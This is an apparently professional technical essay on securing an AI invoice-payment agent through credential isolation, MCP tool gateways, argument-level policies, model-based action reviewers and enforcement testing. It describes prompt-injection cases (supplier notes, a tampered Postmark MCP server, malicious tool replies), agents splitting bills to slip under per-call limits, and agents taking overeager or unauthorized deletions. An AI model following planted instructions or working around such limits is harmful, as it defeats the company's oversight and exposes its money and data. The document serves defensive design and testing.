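The finance system's credential should stay outside the sandbox, as the user's GitHub token does in Claude Code on the web. There, the sandbox holds only a restricted credential for Anthropic's Git proxy, which checks the repository and branch before adding the token.

Code that stole the credential in the sandbox could not use it to sign in to GitHub, only to ask the proxy for actions the session was already allowed to take. Anthropic also keeps developers' signing keys outside the sandbox. These controls do not make the code changes themselves safe, since faulty code sent to the right branch would pass the repository and branch checks.

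Kodathala's gateway applies the same principle to other services. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway looks up the real value only after authorizing the call.

The invoice agent's harness should have one credential for the gateway, and the gateway should have a different one for the finance system. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids MCP servers to pass along the tokens they receive. A server must also reject any token that was not issued for it, because otherwise someone who stole a token for one service could use it at another. If a gateway passes tokens along, the business system may log the action under the wrong identity.

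The finance system's own log records every draft under the agent's account, so it doesn't show which clerk the agent was acting for. Errico and colleagues describe the same problem at companies whose employees all share one key, and prefer separate sign-ins for each user. If the finance system can't support that for the agent, the gateway has to record the clerk's identity with each call.

### Tools that change after approval

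An administrator can evaluate a tool only as it exists at the time of approval. In September 2025, according to Errico and colleagues, someone altered an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark so that it secretly copied every message to an outside address. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week, and users who automatically installed the latest version began leaking their email without making any new decision.

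MCP servers often change even when nobody intends harm. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changes to their description, software packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the names stayed the same but the description or destination changed. Most of the servers with silent changes had a new description, which may well have been harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers had a remote address that now pointed to a different host.

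Kraishan does not claim that these moves were malicious and expects that most were routine. But neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so it cannot show when a server has changed what its tools do. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with changing servers, tracked individual tools. In the latest versions of the servers it covered, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

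An MCP server can notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. But Errico and colleagues report that nearly all the programs that connect agents to MCP servers enable new tools automatically, so if a server adds a tool for deleting records, the agent gets access to it immediately. They recommend that a gateway refuse any tool missing from its allowlist, tell the agent that the tool is unavailable and alert an administrator.

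The gateway can extend this to existing tools by saving a copy of each approved definition and refusing any tool whose definition no longer matches. For servers the company runs, the company can also pin the exact software version and repeat the full review before any update. Kraishan recommends recording the approved host for remote servers and the fingerprint of each software package, then warning the user about any difference.

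None of these comparisons detects a remote server whose behavior changes while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) looked for such cases by sending identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools began to return different results although their servers' recorded versions had not changed. In a simulated takeover, a gate that tested tools' behavior before use reduced the share of corrupted results from 6.3% to 1.7%. A company that cannot tolerate the remaining corrupted results should run the tool itself.

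A tool's own description of its risks is not a reliable safeguard. MCP servers can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and a harness may use that label to decide whether to ask a person for approval before running it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. They advise companies to enforce guarantees through network controls, sandboxes and other mechanisms that do not rely on the label.

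### Inspecting and recording what comes back

A trustworthy tool can still return harmful text. If a supplier can add a note to an order, looking up that order in the finance system may bring the supplier's instructions into the prompt. A malicious server can also put instructions in its own replies. Errico and colleagues built a demonstration server whose reply to an ordinary call told the agent that the company required it to collect confidential settings and send them back.

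The gateway can reduce the risk by returning less. For an order, it could pass on the order number, items, quantities and prices, and drop the notes. An MCP tool can specify the form of its results in an output schema, and the standard advises clients to check results against that schema. A numeric field can't hold an instruction, though the number may be wrong. Item descriptions still have to be text, so some risk remains.

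Gateways can also scan replies for passwords, personal data and suspicious instructions. Errico and colleagues recommend this but do not measure how much the filters catch. Kodathala's gateway relies on refusing the calls that injected instructions lead to, and does not scan for the instructions themselves. That approach is safer for the invoice agent, because filters will sometimes miss a cleverly worded note.

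An investigator should be able to reconstruct each call from the log. The fields Errico and colleagues list are the user, the time, the session, the original request, the tool and its server, the arguments and the response. Sensitive values in the log need protection too. Racioppi's design can store a fingerprint of a value instead of the value itself, so the company can later prove what the value was.

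Racioppi also links the records by giving each a fingerprint that depends on the previous record's fingerprint. Anyone who edits an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so an outside service periodically timestamps the latest one. Records written since the last timestamp remain open to tampering.

### The invoice agent's policy

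The policy below blocks anything it does not list. The harness sends the gateway a record of which supplier's batch is in progress, and neither the model nor the scripts can change it.

| Tool | Listed for the agent | Rules for the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Search orders | Yes | The supplier must match the current batch |
| Draft a payment | Yes | The supplier must match the batch and have an open order with the given number; the amount must be above zero and no more than $5,000; the call may not contain bank details or free text |
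| Pass an invoice to a clerk | Yes | The invoice must belong to the batch; the reason must come from a fixed list |
| Approve a payment | No | The gateway refuses every call |
| Change a supplier's record | No | The gateway refuses every call |
| Read payroll | No | The gateway refuses every call |

The draft tool takes no bank details because the finance system already holds each supplier's account number. An invoice that lists a new account therefore cannot redirect the money through this tool. The ban on free text prevents the agent from copying an invoice's contents into a payment draft. The ceiling also needs a currency, since a draft for 4,900 euros may be worth more than $5,000. The gateway should convert the amount itself, using the company's exchange-rate table.

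Five calls from one batch show how the rules apply.

| Call | Decision | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the current supplier's open orders | Allowed | The gateway returns the orders without their notes |
| Draft a payment of $4,900 against one of those orders | Allowed | The gateway adds the finance credential, and the draft waits for a person's approval |
| Draft a payment of $5,100 | Refused | The agent receives the reason and passes the invoice to a clerk |
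| Approve the $4,900 draft | Refused | The gateway never listed this tool and has no rule that permits it |
| Search for a different supplier's orders | Refused | The agent's role permits searches, but the supplier does not match the batch |

The finance system would also reject the approval, because the agent's account has no right to approve anything there. The final search passes the role-based rule and fails only the attribute-based one. A policy that listed allowed tools without checking their arguments would have let the agent read a competitor's prices.

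If the gateway reveals the $5,000 ceiling when it refuses the $5,100 draft, the agent might try a smaller amount instead of handing the invoice over. MCP recommends useful error messages so that the model can correct a call and try again, which works well for a misspelled order number. For a draft over the ceiling, the gateway can return a fixed instruction to pass the invoice to a clerk, and log any further drafts for the same order.

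Strict rules will also stop some legitimate payments. In Kodathala's test on simulated banking tasks, a gateway with a list of known payees blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, and the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. The accounts department will have the same problem with each new supplier, whose first invoice has to wait until an employee has created the supplier's record and an order.

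Each rule applies to one call at a time, so two $4,500 drafts for a single $9,000 invoice would both pass. Preventing this kind of harm requires separate limits. The gateway also cannot check a draft against the invoice itself, so a draft based on a misread total would still reach the person who approves payments.

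## Harm done through permitted actions

Suppose an invoice agent may draft no more than $5,000 at a time. A supplier bills the company $58,800, and the agent divides the bill into twelve drafts of $4,900. Each draft names the current supplier and an open order, so the gateway's per-call rules allow all twelve. A hurried clerk may have asked for the split, or the model may have chosen it as a way to finish the task.

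A check on a single call can use only that call and the rules. It cannot detect an error in a $4,900 draft if the invoice is for $490. It also cannot determine whether the draft defeats the purpose of the department's ceiling, which was to send large bills to a clerk, because the rule contains only the number. Nor can it detect whether a draft that is harmless alone is one of twelve that together cause harm.

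### A running limit and the work it blocks

The gateway can keep a running total. With a limit of $20,000 per supplier per day, it allows four of the drafts, which come to $19,600, and refuses the fifth, which would bring the total to $24,500. This caps the damage for the day, but an agent that resumes each morning will have drafted the whole bill by the third day.

The same limit can also block legitimate orders. Suppose a heating firm repairs boilers at six of the company's sites and bills $3,600 for each under a separate order. The first five drafts total $18,000. The sixth would bring the total to $21,600, so the gateway refuses it, although nothing is wrong with it. Raising the limit to $25,000 would allow the sixth repair, but it would also allow a fifth piece of the split bill.

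The two batches differ in their orders, so the company could instead apply the $5,000 ceiling to the combined total of all drafts against one order. That rule would still affect some honest suppliers, such as one who delivers a $12,000 order in four parts.

| Batch | $5,000 per draft | Adding $20,000 per supplier per day | Adding $5,000 per order instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $58,800 bill, split into twelve drafts against one order | All pass | Fifth draft refused | Second draft refused |
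| Six repairs at $3,600, each with its own order | All pass | Sixth draft refused | All pass |
| One $12,000 order, billed in four parts of $3,000 | All pass | All pass | Second draft refused |

The gateway must also keep the running total across sessions, or a new conversation would reset it. It must add each draft to the total before forwarding the call. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together could both be checked against the old total and pass. If the finance system never replies, the gateway should count the draft as made until someone checks.

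### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else leads to use that authority on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that prepares other programs to run, had permission to write in a system folder because it kept statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

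The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights, and the compiler was allowed to write in that folder. The compiler was acting on both its own authority and the user's, and nothing in the request showed which one applied. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references to resources that carry permission to use them. If users had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, a user without a capability for the billing file could not have made the compiler change it.

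The invoice agent is a deputy of this kind. It acts for clerks and has authority over the finance system, and it bases its actions on documents that suppliers wrote.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, measured how much a monitor outside the model helps. A model managed files and read stored records, some of them hostile. The monitor admitted only records with a valid, fresh signature and carried out a deletion only if the system had issued a token, a signed permission limited to one folder. The models never had access to the tokens. Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

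In 750 of the trials, the record was forged, altered, reused, out of date or unsigned, and the monitor rejected it every time before the model ran. In the other 600, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside a token's folder, and every attempt failed. A check that looked only at the text of the file path would have allowed 34 of those attempts.

The checks are deterministic and refuse a bad signature or a wrong folder by design, so these zeros are less impressive than they look. Leong, who narrowed the study's claims in an October revision, describes the result as a test that the checks work correctly, not an estimate of how well they would stop an adaptive attacker.

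The monitor failed to prevent harm when the hostile record had a valid signature and contained a request to delete files inside the permitted folder. The model complied and deleted the files in 31 of 42 trials (74%). Legitimate deletions went through at a similar rate, 120 of 150 (80%). A cap on the length of the models' output lowered both figures, which rose to 36 of 42 and 144 of 150 with a higher cap. The monitor had no information to distinguish the two kinds of request. The permitted folder should therefore be small, since a deceived agent can damage whatever is in it.

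### Rules that take account of earlier calls

A policy can use more history than a running total. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against formally specified rules, lists facts that a decision may depend on. These include the state of the business system, what the user has been shown and whether the agent has already tried the operation.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine from Google that restricts whole sequences of calls. In its example, a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. An allowlist would have to include the tools for listing transactions and sending money, and would then permit any payment to anyone. A rule on the payment's arguments can't specify the right recipient in advance, because the agent learns who that is only by reading the transactions. Sapien's policy requires the agent to list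 the transactions first, and then permits a payment only if its recipient and amount match a sender and an amount in last week's list.

A language model writes each policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads anything from outside, so injected instructions can't influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues assumed an attacker with complete control of the agent and calculated which attacks the policies would still permit. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Tool allowlists ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. Agents completed nearly as much ordinary work as they did without restrictions.

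More engineering would not stop all of the remaining attacks. Tiffany and colleagues argue that generally no policy can allow only appropriate sequences of actions, because whether a sequence is appropriate can depend on things like whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. A vague request also produces a loose policy. But the invoice agent does the same job every day, so the company can write the sequence once and review it. The agent looks up an order, then drafts only against an order that the lookup returned.

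### Where the data came from

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file has an ordinary name. Only the report's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

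Hossain and colleagues built a gate that records this history. When the agent writes a file, the gate marks it as derived from everything the agent read to make it. Before a file leaves, the gate checks those sources against the user's restrictions. Two small models carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 hostile runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. Completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100 of 120 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other. The gate depends on complete records, though. When part of the event record was missing and the gate blocked whatever it could not trace, only 76.7% of legitimate runs finished.

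*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) compares several ways of controlling such flows on real MCP servers. The benchmark was first published in June and revised in November. Its 132 conditions use scripted calls, so they test the policies, not how often a model would attempt a leak.

Per-call permissions checked whether the agent could use each source and destination. A session budget also tracked what the agent had read, and once the agent had read a secret, the budget blocked it from sending anything to the tested files or web addresses. The handle policies gave the agent a reference to a secret instead of its text. The agent could ask to have the secret sent from one tool to another, and the control software checked the secret's label against what the destination was allowed to receive.

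| Workflow | Per-call permissions | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Legitimate work* | | | |
| Copy an internal note to a file | Done | Done | Done |
| Send a public page to a web address | Done | Done | Done |
| Copy a secret to a private file allowed to hold it | Done | Refused | Done |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Done | Refused | Done |
| *Unwanted flows* | | | |
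| Secret to a permitted file or web address | Leaked | Stopped | Stopped |
| Secret whose text the agent already had | Leaked | Stopped | Leaked |
| Secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Write to a file outside the agent's permissions | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Without any controls, all the legitimate work succeeded and every unwanted flow went through. Liu copied the session budget's policy from an existing system, ChainCaps, and the two gave the same results in every workflow ChainCaps ran. Liu implemented the per-call and handle policies in Liu's own runtime and in a separate gateway, and both versions gave the same results throughout. The handle policy also stopped writes after an administrator had withdrawn the handle.

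The delay these controls add is too small to justify avoiding any of them. Copying a file took 2.28 milliseconds without them, and Liu's versions added between 0.03 and 0.31 milliseconds. ChainCaps added 7 to 8 milliseconds, including its own analysis. By comparison, a single request to one of the models in Liu's other tests took 4.6 seconds.

Neither of the stricter policies suits the invoice agent well. A session budget would stop it from drafting a payment after reading an invoice, which is its whole job. Handles suit data that an agent only has to move, but this agent has to read an invoice to match it. The gateway's ban on free text in payment drafts probably protects more than either policy would.

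### Whether a model should judge each action

Fixed rules can't determine whether a clerk wanted a bill split, but a second model that reads the clerk's request might. Claude Code's auto mode takes this approach. Anthropic gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' results. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and text planted in a file doesn't reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also can't check where the agent got, say, a job number.

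In Anthropic's first published test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of overeager actions in a sample of 52 real incidents. Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's reviewer identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark by the user as consent.

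Newer figures vary widely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, which decides whether to allow requested actions outside the sandbox. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

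| Test | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first test: real incidents and ordinary staff use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August 2026: artificial attacks designed to find failures | 7%, down from 12% before fixes | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial overeager actions; real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
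| Yang and colleagues: tasks with unclear limits | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same actions, with the limits stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

Yang and colleagues used tasks that deliberately leave the user's limits unclear. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old test files without saying whose files it may delete. Of the 143 unauthorized actions they recorded, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the tools had returned. The high miss rates therefore reflect missing instructions at least as much as poor judgment, though real requests are often just as vague. A stronger reviewing model did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

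Stating the rules helped far more, and it helped both the agents and their reviewers. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests and reran the tasks, the agents proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. However, these runs didn't include anyone trying to mislead the agents, which makes written rules much less effective.

Even a reviewer that has been given the rules may weigh them against other considerations. When the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer still approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. In 15 of these cases, it cited the action's reversibility or small scope. A reviewer that reasons this way would be poorly suited to checking payments, because a split payment is a series of small, reversible actions.

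Willison rejects model-based protection against prompt injection on principle because it is not deterministic. He wants a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access instead. Trębacz and colleagues concede much of his argument. They do not expect model-based systems to provide deterministic guarantees, and their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

Some evidence favors the reviewers used in auto mode. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were doing. The manual-approval figure is also based on the approvals people actually give, which are often careless.

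Much of the dispute depends on what power the reviewer has. If it can only refuse calls that the fixed rules already allow, a missed danger leaves the company no worse off than having no reviewer, unless people become less careful because they trust it. If it can approve exceptions to those rules, a mistake can let through a call they would have blocked. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation stresses, Codex's reviewer replaces the human approver and does not widen the sandbox's standing permissions, but an action it wrongly approves still runs outside the sandbox.

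Anthropic likewise presents auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox. For the invoice agent, the reviewer should run after the gateway's rules and should only be able to hold a draft for a clerk. It should also be given the department's reasons in writing, for instance that a bill above $5,000 goes to a clerk even if the agent splits it into smaller amounts.

### Approval, reversal and narrower tools

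A person already approves each payment the agent drafts, but twelve drafts of $4,900 scattered through a day's queue look like ordinary payments. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people catch unsafe requests. They asked 80 volunteers to judge agents' requests, half of which were unsafe, on one of four screens. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%. With a screen that stated the combined effect of those steps and linked to the evidence, they approved 24.2%.

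Most of that improvement came from providing the information in any form. The summary screen may have worked better than the log, but the study's results are also consistent with no difference. Volunteers with the summary approved somewhat fewer legitimate requests than those with the conventional prompt (85.8% against 91.7%) and took about 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. At that pace, an approver with 200 drafts a day would spend nearly two hours on them. Still, a line reading "fifth draft against this order, $24,500 so far" would be easy to add and would expose the split bill.

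Software can test some actions before anyone approves them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a reviewer for coding agents that receives a report from a trial run in a sandbox. In one case, the agent proposed exactly the command the user had asked for, but the trial run showed that it would also delete three database tables. The reviewer blocked the command, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user needed. The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command. This method works only when the trial has no outside effects, so a company can use it to test a change on a copy of its database but not to test an email to a supplier.

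Making actions reversible reduces the need to judge each one in advance. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review because version control keeps the earlier versions. The invoice agent's drafts are reversible until someone approves them. The company could extend that period by holding approved payments overnight and comparing the day's totals with its orders. Reversal only works if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it cannot undo a leak of prices.

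Narrower tools remove the choice that causes the harm. The drafting tool could accept only an invoice number, while the finance system calculates the amount from the order and the record of goods received, and allows one draft per invoice. The agent then could not split a bill or enter $4,900 instead of $490. This is close to Hardy's capability, because the agent would have permission to request payment of a particular invoice rather than general permission to draft payments.

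Such a tool works only when the finance system can calculate the amount, but the company wanted an agent for the invoices that don't match. For those, the agent can propose an amount and explain why, but a clerk should enter the draft. If clerks enter the same kind of correction every week, such as a standard delivery charge, the company can add that case to the tool.

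## Testing that the limits are enforced

The invoice agent's limits are settings, rules and account rights, and any of them can look right and have no effect. gVisor silently discards an AppArmor profile copied from another container's configuration, and the example gateway for cloud systems applied its working hours in the wrong time zone. A tester could have found both faults by trying a forbidden action, but not by reading only the configuration or the written policy.

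These tests cover the software around the model. Separate tests of agents' behavior measure how often a model attempts something forbidden.

### The procedure

Take the limit that keeps the agent's scripts from changing suppliers' invoices. A company can test it in six steps:

1. Write the limit as a statement that can be false. "Invoices are protected" is too vague to fail. "No script in the sandbox can change a file in the invoice folder" fails if a single file changes.
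2. Attempt a harmless forbidden action from inside. Put a dummy invoice in the folder and run a script in the sandbox that tries to overwrite it.
3. Confirm the refusal from outside. Compare the dummy invoice on the host with a saved copy.
4. Confirm that permitted work succeeds. A script should still be able to read the invoice and save a result in the working folder.
5. Disable each checking component in turn. If gVisor can't start, for example, the harness should run no scripts at all.
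6. Repeat the tests after every change, including updates to software that the company did not write.

A fixed program should attempt the forbidden actions. If a tester asks the agent to overwrite an invoice and the model declines, the tester still doesn't know whether the folder is protected. The program must also run under the same account and settings as the agent's scripts, or it will test a different sandbox.

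### Attempting forbidden actions safely

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 such attempts, written as small Python programs. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, such as environment variables and the names of other users. Another 17 try to find, change or take ownership of files. The last 15 try to contact outside services or do damage, for instance by filling the disk or shutting the machine down.

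Some of these actions could wreck a badly configured machine, so the researchers used milder stand-ins. One test checks whether the code has permission to write to a protected file, without changing the file. Another checks whether the code can write random data to arbitrary folders, without filling the disk. These tests can suggest that the harm is possible or impossible, but they don't prove either. A company can get stronger evidence by trying to overwrite a dummy file.

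The researchers ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform that assesses AI systems and uses gVisor to isolate untrusted code. Dyff blocked every outside connection and every damaging operation. But the tests found environment variables containing keys and network addresses, which led to a review of what the code needed to see.

SandboxEval records an attempt as denied if the code hits a permission error or doesn't return the expected result. A bug in the test could also prevent the expected result, so an attempt could be recorded as denied even when no limit blocked it. Testers can rule this out by running the same attempt somewhere it should succeed. Rabin and colleagues ran their network tests on an ordinary research laptop, where all of them succeeded.

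The suite is a good start for testing the file and network limits on a Linux sandbox. It has no tests for invoices or payments, so the company has to write those itself.

### Confirming the result from outside

A script's error message or a "denied" entry in a gateway log is weak evidence that nothing happened. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) checks a control's log entries against a separate kernel-level record of what happened on the host. If the log marks an action as denied, the kernel-level record must contain no trace of it.

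Before each run, the researchers try one action that the policy must deny. They start the run only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up would look like one that the agent had bypassed.

One study ran the same 15 actions under eight arrangements of controls. In one arrangement, a gateway and the harness's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and starting programs, took effect without any policy check. A tester who relied on the gateway's log would have seen only actions that had been checked. In another arrangement, the network blocked every route out except the gateway. Two attempts to connect directly failed, and the kernel's record confirmed this.

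In this study, "checked" means only that a control evaluated the action, not that its decision was correct. The researchers say an agent can act through 15 routes, and the 15 actions covered only four of them.

The invoice agent's testers often don't need a kernel sensor. They can check what the agent did using a saved copy of a file, a test server's log and the finance system's records, none of which the agent controls.

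### Checking that permitted work still succeeds

Tests of a policy engine need to measure how many ordinary tasks agents still complete, because a system that refuses everything would also block every attack. In one experiment, *LEANGUARD*, the policy engine with formally specified rules, cut the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the policy in that experiment let agents read data and not change it, so the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The results for telecom tasks are better evidence for the engine, because those tasks rarely required changing data. The success rate of direct attacks on those tasks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed stayed at about 75%.

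Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *GATEWAYBENCH*, which compared seven MCP gateways on 450 tasks. Four gateways give the agent a full list of tools. The other three let it search for tools, so it sees only the ones it finds. The table gives the average for each type of gateway, with no irrelevant tools added. The attacks were indirect, meaning they arrived through tools or the data that tools return.

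| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed, full list | Ordinary tasks completed, search | Attacks that succeeded, full list | Attacks that succeeded, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's Agents SDK | 75.3% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Agents SDK | 87.2% | 85.1% | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | 86.7% | 71.8% | 42.5% | 15.6% |

The first row makes searching look far safer than it is, because the agent in that row failed at most tasks, the attacker's as well as the user's. With Enkrypt, one of the search-based gateways, attacks on that agent succeeded only 11.3% of the time, but the agent completed only 23.3% of its ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.4 and the same gateway, attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time and the agent completed 86.7% of its ordinary tasks.

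The second row is more convincing because the two types of gateway completed nearly the same amount of ordinary work. The remaining difference came almost entirely from attacks placed in the tools. An agent that searches for tools sees fewer of them, so a malicious tool has fewer chances to influence it.

Even that row doesn't show whether any gateway enforces its limits. The researchers ran the gateways in their default configurations and counted how often attacks succeeded, so an attack that the model ignored counts the same as one that a gateway blocked. The main results also come from a single run.

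The invoice agent has only three tools, so it has little to gain from searching for them. With GPT-5.4 and no irrelevant tools, tasks took an average of 20.8 seconds with a full list and 30.1 seconds with a search. Searching became faster only once the number of irrelevant tools reached somewhere between 500 and 1,000.

### Breaking the checks on purpose

For the invoice agent, testers should shut down one component at a time: the outbound proxy, the tool gateway, the gateway's rule evaluator, the log storage and gVisor. Each time, they repeat the forbidden attempts and confirm that the affected work stops. They then restart the component and check that work resumes without creating duplicate drafts.

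A component can also fail while it is running, for example by timing out, returning an error or receiving a request it cannot interpret, and products handle these failures differently. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules, ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. If the ignored rule was a prohibition, a broader permission could let the call through. Cedar's validator can find rules that would cause errors in advance, provided that later requests have the form it expects. *LEANGUARD* instead refuses the call if any relevant rule causes an error. Testers should therefore test each rule with a call that has a missing or malformed field, and check that the call is refused.

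A passing result applies only to the versions tested. Toyoda and colleagues record the exact version of every component so that others can repeat a run. Cedar's developers test supported versions every day and keep a set of useful test cases with each version. The invoice agent's tests are few enough to run every night as well as after each change. The nightly run can catch changes that nobody at the company made, such as an update to a remote service.

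### A test table for the invoice agent

The company needs a test supplier with dummy invoices and orders, and test accounts for two clerks. It should first run the tests on a copy of the finance system. It can then run the tests that leave no lasting changes on the live system, since the live settings may differ from the copy's. A fixed program sends the tool calls using the harness's credential.

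| Area | Statement to test | Harmless attempt | Evidence from outside | Work that must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | No script can change an invoice | Overwrite a dummy invoice | The host's copy is unchanged | Read the invoice and save a result |
| Files | No script can read another supplier's invoices | Open a dummy invoice from a different batch | That invoice's marker text appears in nothing the sandbox returns | Read an invoice from the current batch |
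| Network | No script can reach a server that is not on the allowlist | Contact a test server, both through the proxy and directly | The test server's log shows no contact | Obtain today's exchange rate |
| Tools | The agent cannot approve a payment | Call the approval tool for a dummy draft | The draft is still unapproved in the finance system | Search for the test supplier's orders |
| Arguments | No draft exceeds $5,000 | Request a draft for $5,000.01 | The finance system has no such draft | A draft for exactly $5,000 appears once |
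| Arguments | Drafts against one order total no more than $5,000 | Send two $3,000 drafts at the same moment | The finance system has only one | A single $3,000 draft goes through |
| Identity | The agent's account works only from the gateway | Sign in with it from another server | The finance system logs a refused sign-in | The account works through the gateway |
| Identity | The agent gives no clerk extra rights | Request a draft for a clerk who may not create drafts | The finance system has no new draft | A clerk with that right gets a draft |

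Both the gateway and the finance system should refuse the approval, so a blocked attempt shows only that at least one of them works. To test the finance system alone, the company can permit approvals in the gateway on the test copy and repeat the test. The same method applies wherever one layer could hide a fault in another.

Some limits cover few enough cases to test completely. For example, the company can call every tool the finance connector offers and confirm that exactly three work. Amounts, supplier names and file contents have too many possible values to test them all, so testers have to choose examples.

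### One policy at four checkpoints

A company may check the same policy at several places and expect the same answer at each. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* tests that expectation on Oathpost, a control system for agents that the study's author, Animesh Shaw, built. In Oathpost, a single component evaluates the policy, and calls can reach it from four checkpoints: a wrapper in the agent's code library, a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call, an outbound proxy and an MCP gateway.

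Shaw used 186 cases from the system's tests and generated 1,360 more with unusual values. All but six could go through the decision component. For each case that another checkpoint could handle, Shaw compared that checkpoint's decision, reasons and log entry with those from the code library.

| Checkpoint | Cases compared with the code library | Different answers | No decision | Cases it could not carry | Median delay |
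|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | Baseline | | | | 39.5 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 0 | 5 | 1,188 | 43.9 ms |
| Outbound proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 0 | 367 | 54.7 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 0 | 0 | 1,195 | 91.8 ms |

The checkpoints returned the same decision in all 1,865 comparisons, and repeated runs produced the same results. The same component made every decision, so this consistency is not very surprising. Products that evaluate a policy separately at each checkpoint have more opportunities for inconsistent decisions.

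The five cases without a decision came from a fault in the hook, which measured the size of each call before contacting the decision component. The hook could not process one kind of unusual but valid value and wrongly treated calls containing it as too large. The decision component never received these calls, which the policy would have denied.

When the hook was set to fail closed, it refused these calls but left no record of a decision. When set to fail open, which is Oathpost's default, it did not stop the calls and only added to a count of missing records. Whether such a call would then run depends on the coding agent's own permission rules, which Shaw did not test. The component was running normally throughout, so a test that only switched it off would have missed the fault.

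An allowlist of destinations can have no effect at a gateway that does not supply destinations. If a call reaches Oathpost without one, the decision component treats any rule about destinations as irrelevant and allows the call. In Shaw's tests, the hook and the gateway could not carry some cases, mostly because of how the test software set them up, so the components themselves may cover more. A company still has to test that each rule refuses a prohibited call at every checkpoint where it relies on that rule.

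Shaw also introduced faults to measure how well the tests caught them. In one experiment, a checkpoint dropped a call's arguments before asking for a decision. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, and the tests caught the fault only by comparing the request with the original call. A fault like this does no harm until someone adds a rule that depends on the missing argument. Testers should compare what the gateway received with what the agent sent, even when the decision is correct.

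Shaw then made small changes to the checkpoints' code, and the tests missed 73 of 149. Some of those changes had no effect on behavior, so the tests missed at most 73 real faults. Oathpost's decision component runs two policy engines and returns no answer when they report different broken rules for a call. This exposed most faults in a single engine, but it could not catch a fault in code that both engines share. Five such faults showed up only as mismatches with expected results that a person had written down, as in the invoice agent's table.

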